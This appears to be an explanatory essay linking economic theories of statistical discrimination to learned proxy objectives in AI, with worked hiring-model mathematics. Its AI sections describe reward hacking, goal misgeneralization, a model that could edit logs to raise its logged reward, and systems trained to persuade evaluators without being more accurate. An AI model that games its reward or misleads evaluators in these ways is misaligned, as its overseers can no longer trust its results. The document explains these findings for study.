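# Statistical discrimination theory as a model of learned proxy objectives

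## What are statistical discrimination and learned proxy objectives?

In economics, statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that comes from using a person's group as evidence about something the decision-maker cannot see. The standard example is an employer who turns down a capable applicant because people from the applicant's group have, on average, done worse in the job. This can happen even if the employer has nothing against the group. In AI safety research, a learned proxy objective is a goal that a machine learning system acquires in training because pursuing it scored well, although the system's designers intended a different goal. Economists and AI researchers arrived at these ideas separately, decades apart, and the economic theory is far more developed.

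### A hiring example

Suppose a firm is hiring from two groups of applicants, A and B. It cannot tell at the interview who would do the job well, but it can see each applicant's group and their score out of 100 on a test that is only loosely correlated with ability. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) uses a similar set-up to define discrimination. The firm hires anyone whose score reaches a threshold, and it discriminates if the threshold differs between the groups. For example, if the threshold is 60 for group A and 75 for group B, and an applicant from each group scores 70, the firm hires only the one from group A.

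Employers may prefer not to work with members of group B. Gary Becker built an economic model of this in 1957. In his model, as described in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023), employers become less satisfied as they hire more Black workers, even though Black and white workers are equally productive. This is called taste-based discrimination because the unequal treatment comes from preferences about the group trait itself. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that this distaste costs employers money, so employers without it should earn more and eventually take over the market.

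The firm could also set those thresholds without any distaste. Edmund Phelps, in 1972, and Arrow, in 1973, described statistical discrimination, in which employers who care only about profit still treat the groups differently because they use group membership as information about the applicant. Economists often cite the two papers together, but Fang and Moro (2010) point out in their survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the papers trace inequality to different sources. In Phelps's model, the groups already differ, either in average productivity or in how much a test reveals about their members, and the employer's estimate falls between the applicant's own score and the group's average. In Arrow's model, the groups start out identical, and the employers' beliefs create the difference that confirms them. The beliefs are correct in both models. When employers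 behave the same way but their beliefs about the groups are false, economists call this inaccurate statistical discrimination.

Productivity is the target, the thing the firm cares about. The applicant's group is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the target and that the firm uses in its place. The test score is a direct signal, meaning noisy evidence about the individual applicant. The firm is an optimizer, which here means anything that selects actions or parameters to raise a score, such as profit or the number of correct answers.

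### How a trained system comes to rely on a proxy

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. Instead of writing its rules by hand, the designers choose a score, such as the share of images the model labels correctly or the points it earns in a game. A training procedure then runs the model on examples, measures the score, adjusts the parameters to raise it, and repeats this many times. The score usually depends only on the outputs, so two models that work quite differently inside earn the same score if they give the same answers on every training example.

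*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The doors in every training maze happen to be red, so a rule that gave 1 point for reaching something red would have produced the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, navigate competently to a red object, or simply fail. This maze is a distinguishing case, a situation in which following the proxy (redness) and following the target (doors) lead to different actions. The training contained no such cases. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses them to define shortcuts formally: one feature is a shortcut relative to another when the model's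 performance on examples where the two conflict reveals a stronger mistaken reliance on the first.

Training also systematically favors some features over others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows this for a two-layer network. The network's real task is exclusive-or, answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, but the data also contain a simpler feature that merely correlates with the answer. During training, the simpler feature eventually suppresses the real one.

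AI researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an agent that kept heading for the place where a coin had always been, even after researchers moved the coin. Reward hacking is a different fault, in which the system scores well on the measured reward in ways that fail the target. In another of the report's examples, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being right.

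### Proxy alignment

Earlier writers had discussed trained models that optimize for something themselves under the name "optimization daemons", a term that grew out of discussions of humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues thought that framework potentially misleading and set out to replace it, and the term "proxy alignment" belongs to the vocabulary they introduced. They use "optimizer" more strictly than above: a system counts only if it searches internally through possibilities for the ones that do best by an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and an ordinary image classifier is in this respect more like the bottle cap. The training procedure does search, over parameters, so they call it the base optimizer and its score the base objective. If the trained model also searches, over plans or actions, it is a mesa-optimizer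 (from a Greek word for "below"), and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective, or, in plainer words, its learned objective. Assuming the model is good enough to find the best behaviour by its own lights, the relation between the two is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right],\qquad \pi_{\theta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right]$$

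Here θ stands for the parameters and π for a policy, which is a rule for how to act. On the right, the model picks the policy that does best by the learned objective. On the left, training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. The learned objective affects which parameters training picks only through the behaviour it produces.

In proxy alignment, the learned objective is a proxy for the base objective, and the two rise together throughout training. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates this with two cleaning robots. One maximizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but later, given the chance, it scatters the dust so that it can sweep again. The other maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The first robot's proxy, sweeping,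 causes the floor to be clean, while the second robot cleans the floor because that is the easiest way to collect dust. Both are proxy-aligned because, in the training environment, there is some quantity X such that raising X raises both the learned objective and the base objective.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) quantifies the connection between the observed objective and the model's internal one. For every decision and situation, an outcome that counts as a success by the observed objective also counts as one by the internal objective with probability at least α. If α is high, this might in principle bound how the model behaves in new situations.

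*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a shorter formula, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", and an example of its limits. Suppose a coding model seeks a high reward number in the log files. If its best option is to pass the tests, training selects for it, because passing tests raises both the logged number and the reward used in training. If it can edit the log instead, doing so gains it no influence.

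Richer training data does not always expose a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case where pressing a button lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights the lamp, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it comes from the light. But a model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can, so they score equally in training. The argument was conceptual, without experiments, and they wrote that there was no complete theory of the factors that make such models likely.

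### Who plays the employer?

The parts of the hiring model correspond to parts of the trained system. The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples come from.

| Hiring model | Trained system | In the red-door maze |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Optimizer | The training process, or the trained agent |
| Productivity | Target | Reaching a door |
| Group trait | Proxy | Redness |
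| Test score | Direct signal | Features of the object itself, such as its shape |
| Prior belief about the groups | Training distribution | Mazes in which every door is red |

This analogy draws on two literatures, and no established theory supports it. The first problem is in the top row, where two things in machine learning could correspond to the employer.

The training process is one candidate for the employer's role. It selects parameters that produce an agent that relies on redness, because redness went along with reward in every example. Phelps's employer gives weight to the group for a similar reason. But a training process has no beliefs about doors, and it makes no more decisions once training stops.

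Suppose instead that the decision-maker is the trained agent in a new maze. If its objective is to reach doors and it uses redness as evidence of a door, it is a statistical discriminator, and a clear view of a blue door should change where it goes. If its objective is to reach red things, evidence about doors is irrelevant to that objective, and the agent looks much more like Becker's employer than Phelps's. In that case, training has used the correlation between redness and doors to produce something very like a taste for red things.

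Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could happen because training can reduce the computation a model needs at run time by building in useful proxies as goals, so that the model does not have to infer cause and effect then. They call this pre-computation and compare it to human evolution. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without working out that an injury would slightly lower its chances of having offspring twenty years later.

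Arrow's objection to Becker also loses much of its force here. A prejudiced employer loses money by turning away good applicants. An agent that seeks red things loses no reward as long as every door is red, so training exerts no pressure to remove the goal. It therefore matters which optimizer a claim is about. Better direct signals should make a statistical discriminator rely less on its proxy, but there is no obvious reason they would change an agent whose goal is the proxy. Many trained models may have no internal objective at all, and these can be said to rely on a proxy but not to pursue one.

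The analogy is also imperfect in other rows of the table. Patty and Penn observe that theories of statistical discrimination often treat skill as something people invest in, partly in response to how employers judge them, whereas research on algorithmic fairness usually treats people's traits as fixed. Doors in a maze, unlike the workers in those theories, don't change in response to how they are judged.

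A trained model may not weigh evidence as a rational employer would. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four language models to choose which of two simulated patients should have priority, and compared them with a Bayesian regression fitted to the same eighty labelled examples. Some fields in the patients' descriptions varied with a hidden group. When those fields predicted nothing, switching them to the other group's values moved the language models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points but had no effect on the regression's choices on average. When the fields were predictive, the regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, while the language models' reliance hardly changed. For every point the regression moved, three of the models together moved 0.05 points. The models were reading examples in a prompt, so the result is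 evidence about the trained model in the role of employer and provides little evidence about the training process.

### Economic models of trained systems

Economists and computer scientists have applied a fair amount of economic theory to AI, most of it from areas other than statistical discrimination. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the usual choice, the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent whose actions may not serve their interests.

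- Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function that omits part of what people value to a contract that cannot cover every contingency.
- Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a model of employees with several tasks, and derive that an AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out.
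- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that agents will optimize measurable proxies, such as task completion, where nobody verifies the rest.
- Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy whose AI agents divert computing capacity to a proxy score, and asks how far market prices restrain them. The agents' taste for the proxy is an assumption of the model.
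- Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, treat the training score as an incentive scheme. In their chest X-ray application, weighting pneumonia cases 99 to 1 during training did worse, even by that weighted standard, than training without the weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards.
- Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study agents that must trade a task off against a rule of conduct, in an environment that copies the successful ones. The fastest-growing population takes each action as often as the environment rewards it.

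Brennan and colleagues come closest to an economic theory of where learned goals come from, which they base on evolutionary economics. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), a computer science paper, extends learning theory to the question of how many proxies a learner must observe before it does well on the wider family they belong to. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) uses discrimination theory to study how to constrain people who act on beliefs that come from machine learning. None of these works derives a theory of learned goals from discrimination theory.

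The closest precedent is *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, a 2021 paper by Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They trained agents in a simulated game where players pair up to row boats across a river. Some players row well and others row badly, and every player is either purple or teal. Each training community had ten good rowers and ten bad ones, and ten players of each colour. The researchers varied only how strongly colour correlated with rowing ability. They then tested the agents among new players whose colour was unrelated to ability. Agents from communities with a strong correlation kept choosing partners by colour, although they could have watched who rowed well.

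The details only partly fit the economic theory. A pure reward maximizer should fully exploit any correlation it can detect, but the agents' reliance on colour rose roughly in proportion to the bias in their training. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suspect a kind of hedging, since the players in each episode were drawn at random from the community. The researchers measured whom the agents chose, which doesn't show whether the agents were pursuing colour for its own sake or still treating it as evidence of good rowing.

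## Why would an unprejudiced optimizer rely on a proxy?

An employer with nothing against either group can still judge applicants more accurately by considering their group, because a test score reveals only part of what the employer wants to know. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares this employer to a traveller deciding whether to eat at the hotel or elsewhere in a strange town. A traveller who always eats out without checking will sometimes miss a better meal at the hotel. The rule is still rational if finding out about restaurants takes enough time or money and the traveller believes the hotel's food is worse at least half the time.

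### Estimating productivity from a noisy score

Phelps turned this into a statistical model in which productivity within a group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance s². The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a variance of 100 means that workers typically differ from their group's average by about 10 points. The employer cannot see a worker's productivity q, only a test score y, which equals q plus a random error with mean zero and variance n². A larger n² means a noisier test.

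Given a score, some values of q are more plausible than others. A value far from m is rare in the group, and a value far from y would require a large test error. For bell curves, the plausibility of each q is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(q-m)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(y-q)^2}{2n^2}\right)$$

The most plausible q makes the two squared terms add up to as little as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (q − m)/s² = (y − q)/n², and solving for q gives the employer's estimate:

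$$\hat{q}=w\,y+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

The curve of plausible values is a bell curve, so its peak is also its average, and the estimate is the worker's expected productivity. A precise test has a w close to 1, and a very noisy one has a w close to 0.

Suppose mean productivity is 100 in group A and 90 in group B, the variance of productivity is 100 in both, and one applicant from each group scores 110. If the noise variance is also 100, then w is 0.5. Each estimate is then halfway between the applicant's score and their group's mean, which gives 105 for the applicant from A and 100 for the applicant from B.

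| Noise variance | Weight on the score (w) | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8 | 108 | 106 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 102.5 | 95 | 7.5 |

The two applicants have the same score, so the score cancels when we subtract one estimate from the other. The remaining gap is (1 − w) times the 10-point difference in group means. Reliance on the proxy therefore grows as the direct signal gets worse. With a perfect test, the gap would be zero even though the group means still differed, and with a worthless test it would be the full 10 points.

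The same arithmetic means the two groups need different test scores to be hired. A firm that hires anyone with an estimated productivity of at least 100 accepts group A applicants with a score of at least 100, however noisy the test. Group B applicants need at least 102.5 when the noise variance is 25, 110 when it is 100, and 130 when it is 300.

### Equal groups with unequal noise

An employer can treat equal scores differently even when the groups have the same average productivity. Suppose productivity has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100 in both groups, but the noise in the scores has a variance of 100 for group A and 300 for group B. The employer then gives a score a weight of 0.5 if it comes from A and 0.25 if it comes from B, so estimates for B stay closer to the mean. A score of 120 yields estimates of 110 for A and 105 for B, while a score of 80 yields 90 and 95.

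A test might be noisier for one group for several reasons. Fang and Moro mention language barriers between employers and minority workers, and *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) adds that some candidates have fewer resources to prepare. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

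Later economists usually mean this version by Phelps's "Case 2". In Phelps's own paper it is a brief "further case". His Case 2 is about a group whose members vary more in productivity, which has the opposite effect. If the noise variance is 100 for everyone but productivity in group B has a variance of 300, a score of 120 yields an estimate of 115 for B and 110 for A, because the employer finds a very good score more believable from a group that contains more very good workers.

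### Does anyone lose on average?

Aigner and Cain accepted the formula but denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination, which they defined as a group's average pay being out of proportion to its average productivity. This cannot happen if firms pay each worker their estimated productivity, because the average score in a group is m, so the average estimate is wm + (1 − w)m = m. In the unequal-noise example, both groups earn 100 on average because the low scorers in group B gain what its high scorers lose.

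Aigner and Cain also objected that Phelps had assumed a difference in average ability at the outset, since discrimination means different pay for the same ability. If group B averages 90, paying A and B equally for equal scores would underpay A relative to what its members produce. I think this objection shows that Phelps's model can't explain average pay gaps between equally productive groups. But it applies only to averages, and they acknowledged that two equally able workers from different groups can still expect different pay.

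Their own repair was to make employers averse to risk. Suppose an employer's satisfaction with a worker of productivity q is

$$U(q)=a-b\,e^{-cq},\qquad b,c>0$$

so that a bad hire hurts more than an equally good one helps. Such an employer ranks applicants by their estimated productivity minus c/2 times the variance that remains once the score is known. That remaining variance is s²(1 − w), which comes to 50 for group A and 75 for group B. If c is 0.2, the employer deducts 5 points from every applicant in A and 7.5 from every applicant in B. Average pay is then 95 and 92.5, although the groups are equally productive.

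Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion explained much. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, and the least risk-averse employers should bid up group B's wages, much as Arrow expected unprejudiced employers to do in Becker's model. A large wage discount would also make it profitable to develop better tests for group B. They thought pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent between Black and white workers with the same schooling were too large for risk aversion to explain. The model also implies that group B earns more than group A at low scores (below 90 in this example), and they knew of no data showing that.

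Risk aversion restores an average gap, and Onuchic points out that one also appears if pay rises more and more steeply with the estimate. Group A's estimates are more spread out, so more of its members reach the steep part of the pay scale.

### Picking only the top candidates

A hiring threshold has a similar effect. The variance of the estimates within a group is ws², so in the unequal-noise example the estimates have a standard deviation of about 7.1 in group A and 5 in group B. If the firm hires everyone with an estimate of at least 110, it hires about 8% of group A and 2% of group B. At a threshold of 120, it hires roughly 1 in 430 from A and 1 in 32,000 from B. A low threshold reverses the advantage. At 90, the firm hires 92% of A and 98% of B.

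Aigner and Cain described an extreme case in which the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other. A worthless test leaves every applicant's estimate at the group average, so a firm that hires only applicants it estimates to be above average hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

*Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996) replaces the fixed bar with a competition among applicants. The employers in this model don't prefer their own group, and everyone knows the groups are equally good. But employers can judge applicants from their own background more accurately, and they hire the best prospects from a large pool. Fang and Moro explain that the model represents this accuracy as a larger number of signals from the favored group. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the favored group fills every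 position approaches one.

The unequal-noise example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose there is one job, and equal numbers of applicants from each group.

| Applicants from each group | Chance that the top estimate is from group A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With one applicant from each group, the extra noise in group B's scores doesn't change either group's chance of winning. With a thousand from each, the winner needs a very high estimate, and the employer hardly ever trusts a group B score enough to form an estimate that high. Cornell and Welch expected this kind of exclusion to be more likely where quality matters but is hard to observe, there are many applicants, and interviews are cheap.

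In *Discrimination in Hiring*, Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2023) found signs that managers judge applicants of their own race more accurately, using records of 48,755 newly hired salespeople at a large American retailer. Managers who judge these applicants more accurately should hire fewer weak ones, so same-race hires should sell more on average and their sales should vary less. Among Black and Hispanic managers and workers, same-race hires were 2.1 percentage points more productive, and the variance of their productivity was 82% of the variance among cross-race hires. For white and Black pairs, the researchers could not distinguish unequal accuracy from favoritism or better teamwork within a race.

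Software that draws up shortlists can produce the same pattern. In an experiment from *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (2022), the researchers made a classifier less accurate for a minority group only. As its accuracy fell, shortlists drawn from the whole pool contained fewer people from that group. A version with diversity requirements still found enough qualified candidates in both groups.

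More testing can also help, but it means treating the groups differently. In the example, averaging three independent tests for each group B applicant, while group A applicants take only one, would cut group B's noise variance from 300 to 100, the same as group A's. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, proved more generally that when noise differs between groups, an employer cannot give everyone the same number of tests, apply the same decision rule and get the same outcomes in both groups.

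### A least-squares learner finds the same weights

Phelps's formula doesn't require the employer to think about groups. Phelps described the estimate as a least-squares prediction, the one with the smallest average squared error. Aigner and Cain added that employers could fit this prediction to data, because they can measure workers' productivity after hiring them.

Suppose a program receives records of past workers, each with a score, a group (0 for A and 1 for B) and the productivity later observed. It makes predictions of the form

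$$\hat{q}=a+b\cdot\text{score}+c\cdot\text{group}$$

and training chooses a, b and c to minimize the average squared error. At the minimum, the errors must average zero within each group, since otherwise a change in a or c would reduce them. They must also be uncorrelated with the score within the groups, since otherwise a change in b would help. It follows that b is the covariance of score and productivity within a group, divided by the variance of the score. The test error is independent of productivity, so the covariance is s² and the variance is s² + n². Their ratio is w, exactly as in Phelps's formula.

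With means of 100 and 90 and a noise variance of 100, the fitted rule is

$$\hat{q}=50+0.5\cdot\text{score}-5\cdot\text{group}$$

A score of 110 yields predictions of 105 for group A and 100 for group B, as before. A program that learns in small steps arrives at c = −5 because lowering c reduces the error as long as its predictions for group B are too high on average. The program receives group membership as a column of zeros and ones, and it would use the color of the application form in the same way if that predicted productivity equally well.

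When the noise differs between groups, the program also needs a term that multiplies group by score, so that the two groups can have different slopes. More flexible models have the same optimum, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average productivity of workers with the same inputs, which Phelps's formula calculates. But if the records contain a faulty measure of productivity, the program will fit that measure instead.

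More data doesn't remove the reliance on the group. Khani and Liang (2019) showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that a least-squares learner with access to group membership relies on it more as its other inputs get noisier, even with infinite data and the same noise for everyone. They also found that the effects can persist after their cause is gone. For example, if group B's average rose to 100, the rule above would keep deducting 5 points until someone retrained it.

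This equivalence covers only part of what happens in machine learning. The formula implies that a learner with a perfect direct signal should give the proxy no weight. Yet the two-layer network trained on exclusive-or came to favor a simpler feature even though its other inputs determined the answer. Noise cannot explain that, so statistical discrimination is at best one of several reasons why trained systems rely on proxies. The equivalence also does not explain how a system could come to pursue a proxy.

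### What "rational" means here

The estimate is rational in the sense that no other rule based on the same score and group has a smaller average squared error. In the example with means of 100 and 90 and a noise variance of 100, that error is 50. If the groups are equally large, the best straight-line rule that ignores the group has an error of about 55.6. The errors with and without the group are 20 and 20.8 when the noise variance is 25, and 75 and 88.2 when it is 300. The proxy therefore reduces the employer's error only slightly when the test is accurate, and considerably more when it is noisy.

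Even the best estimate is often wrong about individuals. An average squared error of 50 means that the employer typically misjudges a worker by about 7 points. The formula also produces estimates when the employer's beliefs are false. If group B really averages 100 but the employer believes it averages 90, the employer gives a B applicant who scores 110 an estimate of 100 instead of the correct 105. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, and the estimate is no longer the best possible.

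Calling the employer "rational" also doesn't mean that it had to rely on such a poor test. Some newer models treat how employers learn about workers as something employers choose. This undermines what Onuchic describes as a cynical reading of Phelps, in which how employers learn is simply a fact about the world and there is no point in fighting "efficient" discrimination.

A rational estimate can still be discriminatory. In *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Lang and Lehmann (2012) count racial profiling as discrimination whether it rests on reason, experience or prejudice. Phelps did not claim to know how much discrimination in practice was statistical, but he thought the statistical kind was just as damaging to its victims and just as important for social policy to counter.

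## When is accurate, rational proxy use still harmful?

A firm can have accurate beliefs about both groups, weigh the evidence as well as possible, and still harm the people it judges. From here on, we assume that employers' beliefs about the groups are correct, so none of the harm comes from mistaken averages.

### Unequal errors

In the earlier example, the firm's applicants average a productivity of 100 in group A and 90 in group B, and productivity within each group and test noise each have a variance of 100. The firm hires anyone with an estimated productivity of at least 100, so a group A applicant needs a test score of 100 and a group B applicant needs 110. If an applicant from each group has a true productivity of 105, the firm would gain by hiring either. The applicant from A is hired unless the test understates their productivity by more than 5 points. Test errors are typically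 about 10 points, so this applicant has about a 69% chance of getting the job. The applicant from B is hired only if the test overstates their productivity by at least 5 points, which has about a 31% chance of happening. A group B applicant would need a true productivity of 115 to have the same 69% chance.

The gap is just as wide across whole groups. Among applicants whose true productivity is at least 100, the firm rejects 25% from group A and 67% from group B. Among those below 100, it hires 25% from A and 3% from B.

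The firm can't do better with the information it has. A group B applicant who scores 105 has an expected productivity of 97.5, so hiring such applicants would lose money on average. Some of them have a productivity of 105 or more, but the firm can't tell which. It rejects them because other members of their group are less productive on average, which they did not cause and cannot change. Comparing group averages doesn't reveal this harm, because the average estimate in each group equals the group's average productivity.

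The size of the gap depends on the test. These are the chances for the same two workers when the test is more or less noisy:

| Noise variance | Worker from A | Worker from B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 69% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% |
| 300 | 61% | 7% |

A better test helps both workers, but it helps the one from group B far more.

### Less reason to acquire skills

In these examples, workers' productivity is fixed. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, let workers raise theirs by paying for training. The two groups in their model are equally talented, but the test is noisier for group B. As Fang and Moro set it out, a worker with talent a who buys X units of training has productivity

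$$q=a+bX,\qquad \text{at a cost of } \tfrac{1}{2}cX^2$$

so each further unit costs more than the last. Employers pay workers their estimated productivity, which is w times the score plus (1 − w) times the group's mean. One more unit of training raises the worker's expected score by b, but it raises their expected pay by only wb. The worker stops buying when the next unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when cX = wb. The chosen amount of training is therefore

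$$X^{*}=\frac{b}{c}\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

The second fraction is w, Phelps's weight on the score. A noisier test makes it smaller, so workers from group B buy less training.

The rest of the return, (1 − w)b, goes to the group. Training raises the group's average productivity, and employers then raise their estimates of everyone in it. But one worker has a negligible effect on the average, and so has no reason to consider this benefit when deciding whether to train. Both groups therefore train less than they would with a perfect test.

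Suppose talent averages 90 in both groups with a variance of 100, each unit of training adds 10 points of productivity, and c is 5. With a perfect test, everyone would buy 2 units. If the test's noise variance is 100 for group A and 300 for group B, workers in A buy 1 unit and workers in B buy half a unit. Average productivity is then 100 in group A and 95 in group B, so employers who expect this gap are correct.

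This model produces an average pay gap between equally talented groups, which Phelps's could not, without assuming that employers are averse to risk. By Aigner and Cain's definition, it still contains no economic discrimination, because each group's average pay is proportional to its average productivity. But that definition takes productivity as given, and here group B is less productive because employers can't judge its members as accurately.

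### Beliefs that make themselves true

Lundberg and Startz assume that the test is noisier for one group, but Arrow's 1973 model needs no initial difference between the groups. Fang and Moro list what Arrow's argument requires: employers can see a worker's race for free, they must pay to learn the worker's true productivity, and they have some prior idea of how productive each group is.

Firms in Arrow's model have skilled and unskilled jobs. Anyone can do the unskilled job, while the skilled job takes training, which costs some workers more than others. To find out whether a worker is skilled, a firm must pay a testing cost r. It then pays the worker a wage if they are skilled and nothing if they are not. Let f be the value of what a skilled worker produces and π the share of the worker's group that is skilled. Competition drives expected profits to zero, so the testing cost must equal the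 expected surplus:

$$r=\pi\,(f-\text{wage}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{wage}=f-\frac{r}{\pi}$$

If f is 10 and r is 1, the skilled wage is 8 in a group where half the workers are skilled. In a group where only one in five is skilled, the firm must pay for five tests to find one skilled worker, and the wage is 5. Suppose the unskilled wage is 3. Training then raises pay by 5 in the first group and by 2 in the second. If training costs are the same in both groups, with half the workers able to train for less than 5 and a fifth for less than 2, then half of the first group and a fifth of the second will train, and employers are right about both.

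Fang and Moro point out a flaw in this model. An unskilled worker who applies for the skilled job gets nothing, while the unskilled job pays a positive wage, so no unskilled worker should apply. If none did, every applicant would be skilled and firms would have no reason to test.

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed a more careful version that moves the discrimination from wages to job assignment, because unequal pay for the same work flagrantly violates employment law and is relatively easy to detect. In their model, everyone on a given task earns the same, but one group is less likely to get the better task.

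Workers first decide whether to become qualified, each knowing what it would cost them. Many employers then meet workers at random. An employer sees a worker's group and a signal θ between 0 and 1, such as a test result or an interview impression. High signals are relatively more common among qualified workers. The employer then assigns the worker to an ordinary task or to a demanding one that pays the worker a premium ω. The employer gains x_q by giving the demanding task to a qualified worker, loses x_u by giving it to an unqualified one, and breaks even on the ordinary task.

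An employer who believes that a share π of the group is qualified combines this belief with the signal by Bayes' rule. Assigning the worker to the demanding task pays off if

$$\frac{f_q(\theta)}{f_u(\theta)}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{x_u}{x_q}$$

where f_q and f_u are the densities of the signal for qualified and unqualified workers. The left side measures how strongly the signal suggests that the worker is qualified. The right side is the strength of evidence the employer needs, and it rises as π falls. The employer therefore sets a threshold for each group, and the threshold is higher for the group it thinks less of.

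Workers compare the cost of becoming qualified with the better chance it gives them. If F_q and F_u are the probabilities that a qualified and an unqualified worker fall below the threshold t, the expected benefit of becoming qualified is

$$I(t)=\omega\,\bigl[F_u(t)-F_q(t)\bigr]$$

This is zero if the threshold is so low that everyone passes or so high that nobody does, and it peaks somewhere in between. A worker becomes qualified if their cost is no more than I(t). Let G(c) be the share of workers whose cost is at most c, and t(π) the threshold that employers set when they believe π. An equilibrium is a belief that comes true:

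$$\pi=G\bigl(I(t(\pi))\bigr)$$

If this equation has more than one solution, two identical groups can end up at different ones.

### A worked example with two identical groups

Suppose the signal θ has density 2θ for qualified workers and 2(1 − θ) for unqualified ones. The employer gains as much from assigning a qualified worker to the demanding task as it loses from assigning an unqualified one, and workers assigned to that task earn a premium of 1. In each group, becoming qualified costs 0.1 for 20% of workers, 0.4 for another 40%, and 0.9 for the remaining 40%.

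With equal gains and losses, the employer assigns a worker to the demanding task if the worker is at least 50% likely to be qualified. This requires πθ ≥ (1 − π)(1 − θ), which simplifies to θ ≥ 1 − π, so the threshold t is 1 − π. A qualified worker falls below it with probability t², and an unqualified worker with probability 2t − t². The benefit of becoming qualified is the difference, 2t(1 − t).

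If employers believe that 20% of group B is qualified, they set a threshold of 0.8, and the benefit is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Only workers with a cost of 0.1 find this worthwhile, and they make up 20% of the group, so the belief is correct. If employers believe that 60% of group A is qualified, the threshold is 0.4 and the benefit is 0.48. This is enough for workers with a cost of 0.1 or 0.4, who make up 60% of the group, so this belief is also correct.

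| | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 20% | 60% |
| Signal threshold | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of the better task if qualified | 36% | 84% |
| Chance of the better task if unqualified | 4% | 36% |
| Share on the better task | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| Employer's average gain per worker | 0.04 | 0.36 |

A qualified worker from group B has the same 36% chance as an unqualified worker from group A.

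There is also a trivial equilibrium in which nobody in a group is qualified. If employers believe this, they never give the group's members the demanding task, so nobody in the group has a reason to become qualified.

Multiple equilibria do not always arise. If the premium were 0.5 instead of 1, the benefit could never exceed 0.25, and the 60% outcome would disappear.

Coate and Loury also ask whether an equilibrium survives small errors. Suppose employers start with a slightly wrong belief, workers respond to the resulting threshold, and employers then adopt the true share of qualified workers as their new belief. In this example, any starting belief between about 5% and 28% leads to 20% in the next round, any belief between about 28% and 72% leads to 60%, and any belief below 5% leads to zero. All three equilibria are therefore stable, and a small improvement in employers' opinion of group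 B would not last. Too much optimism also fails, because at a belief of 80% the threshold is so low that unqualified workers often pass, and only 20% of the group chooses to become qualified. Quotas can backfire in this model for a similar reason.

### Why nobody corrects it

All group B workers and their employers would gain if group B moved from 20% to 60%. Workers' expected payoff, net of any cost of becoming qualified, would rise from 0.26 to 0.74 for those with the lowest cost, from 0.04 to 0.44 for the middle group, and from 0.04 to 0.36 for those who never become qualified. Employers would earn nine times as much per group B worker. Group A would lose nothing, because the groups in this model don't affect each other.

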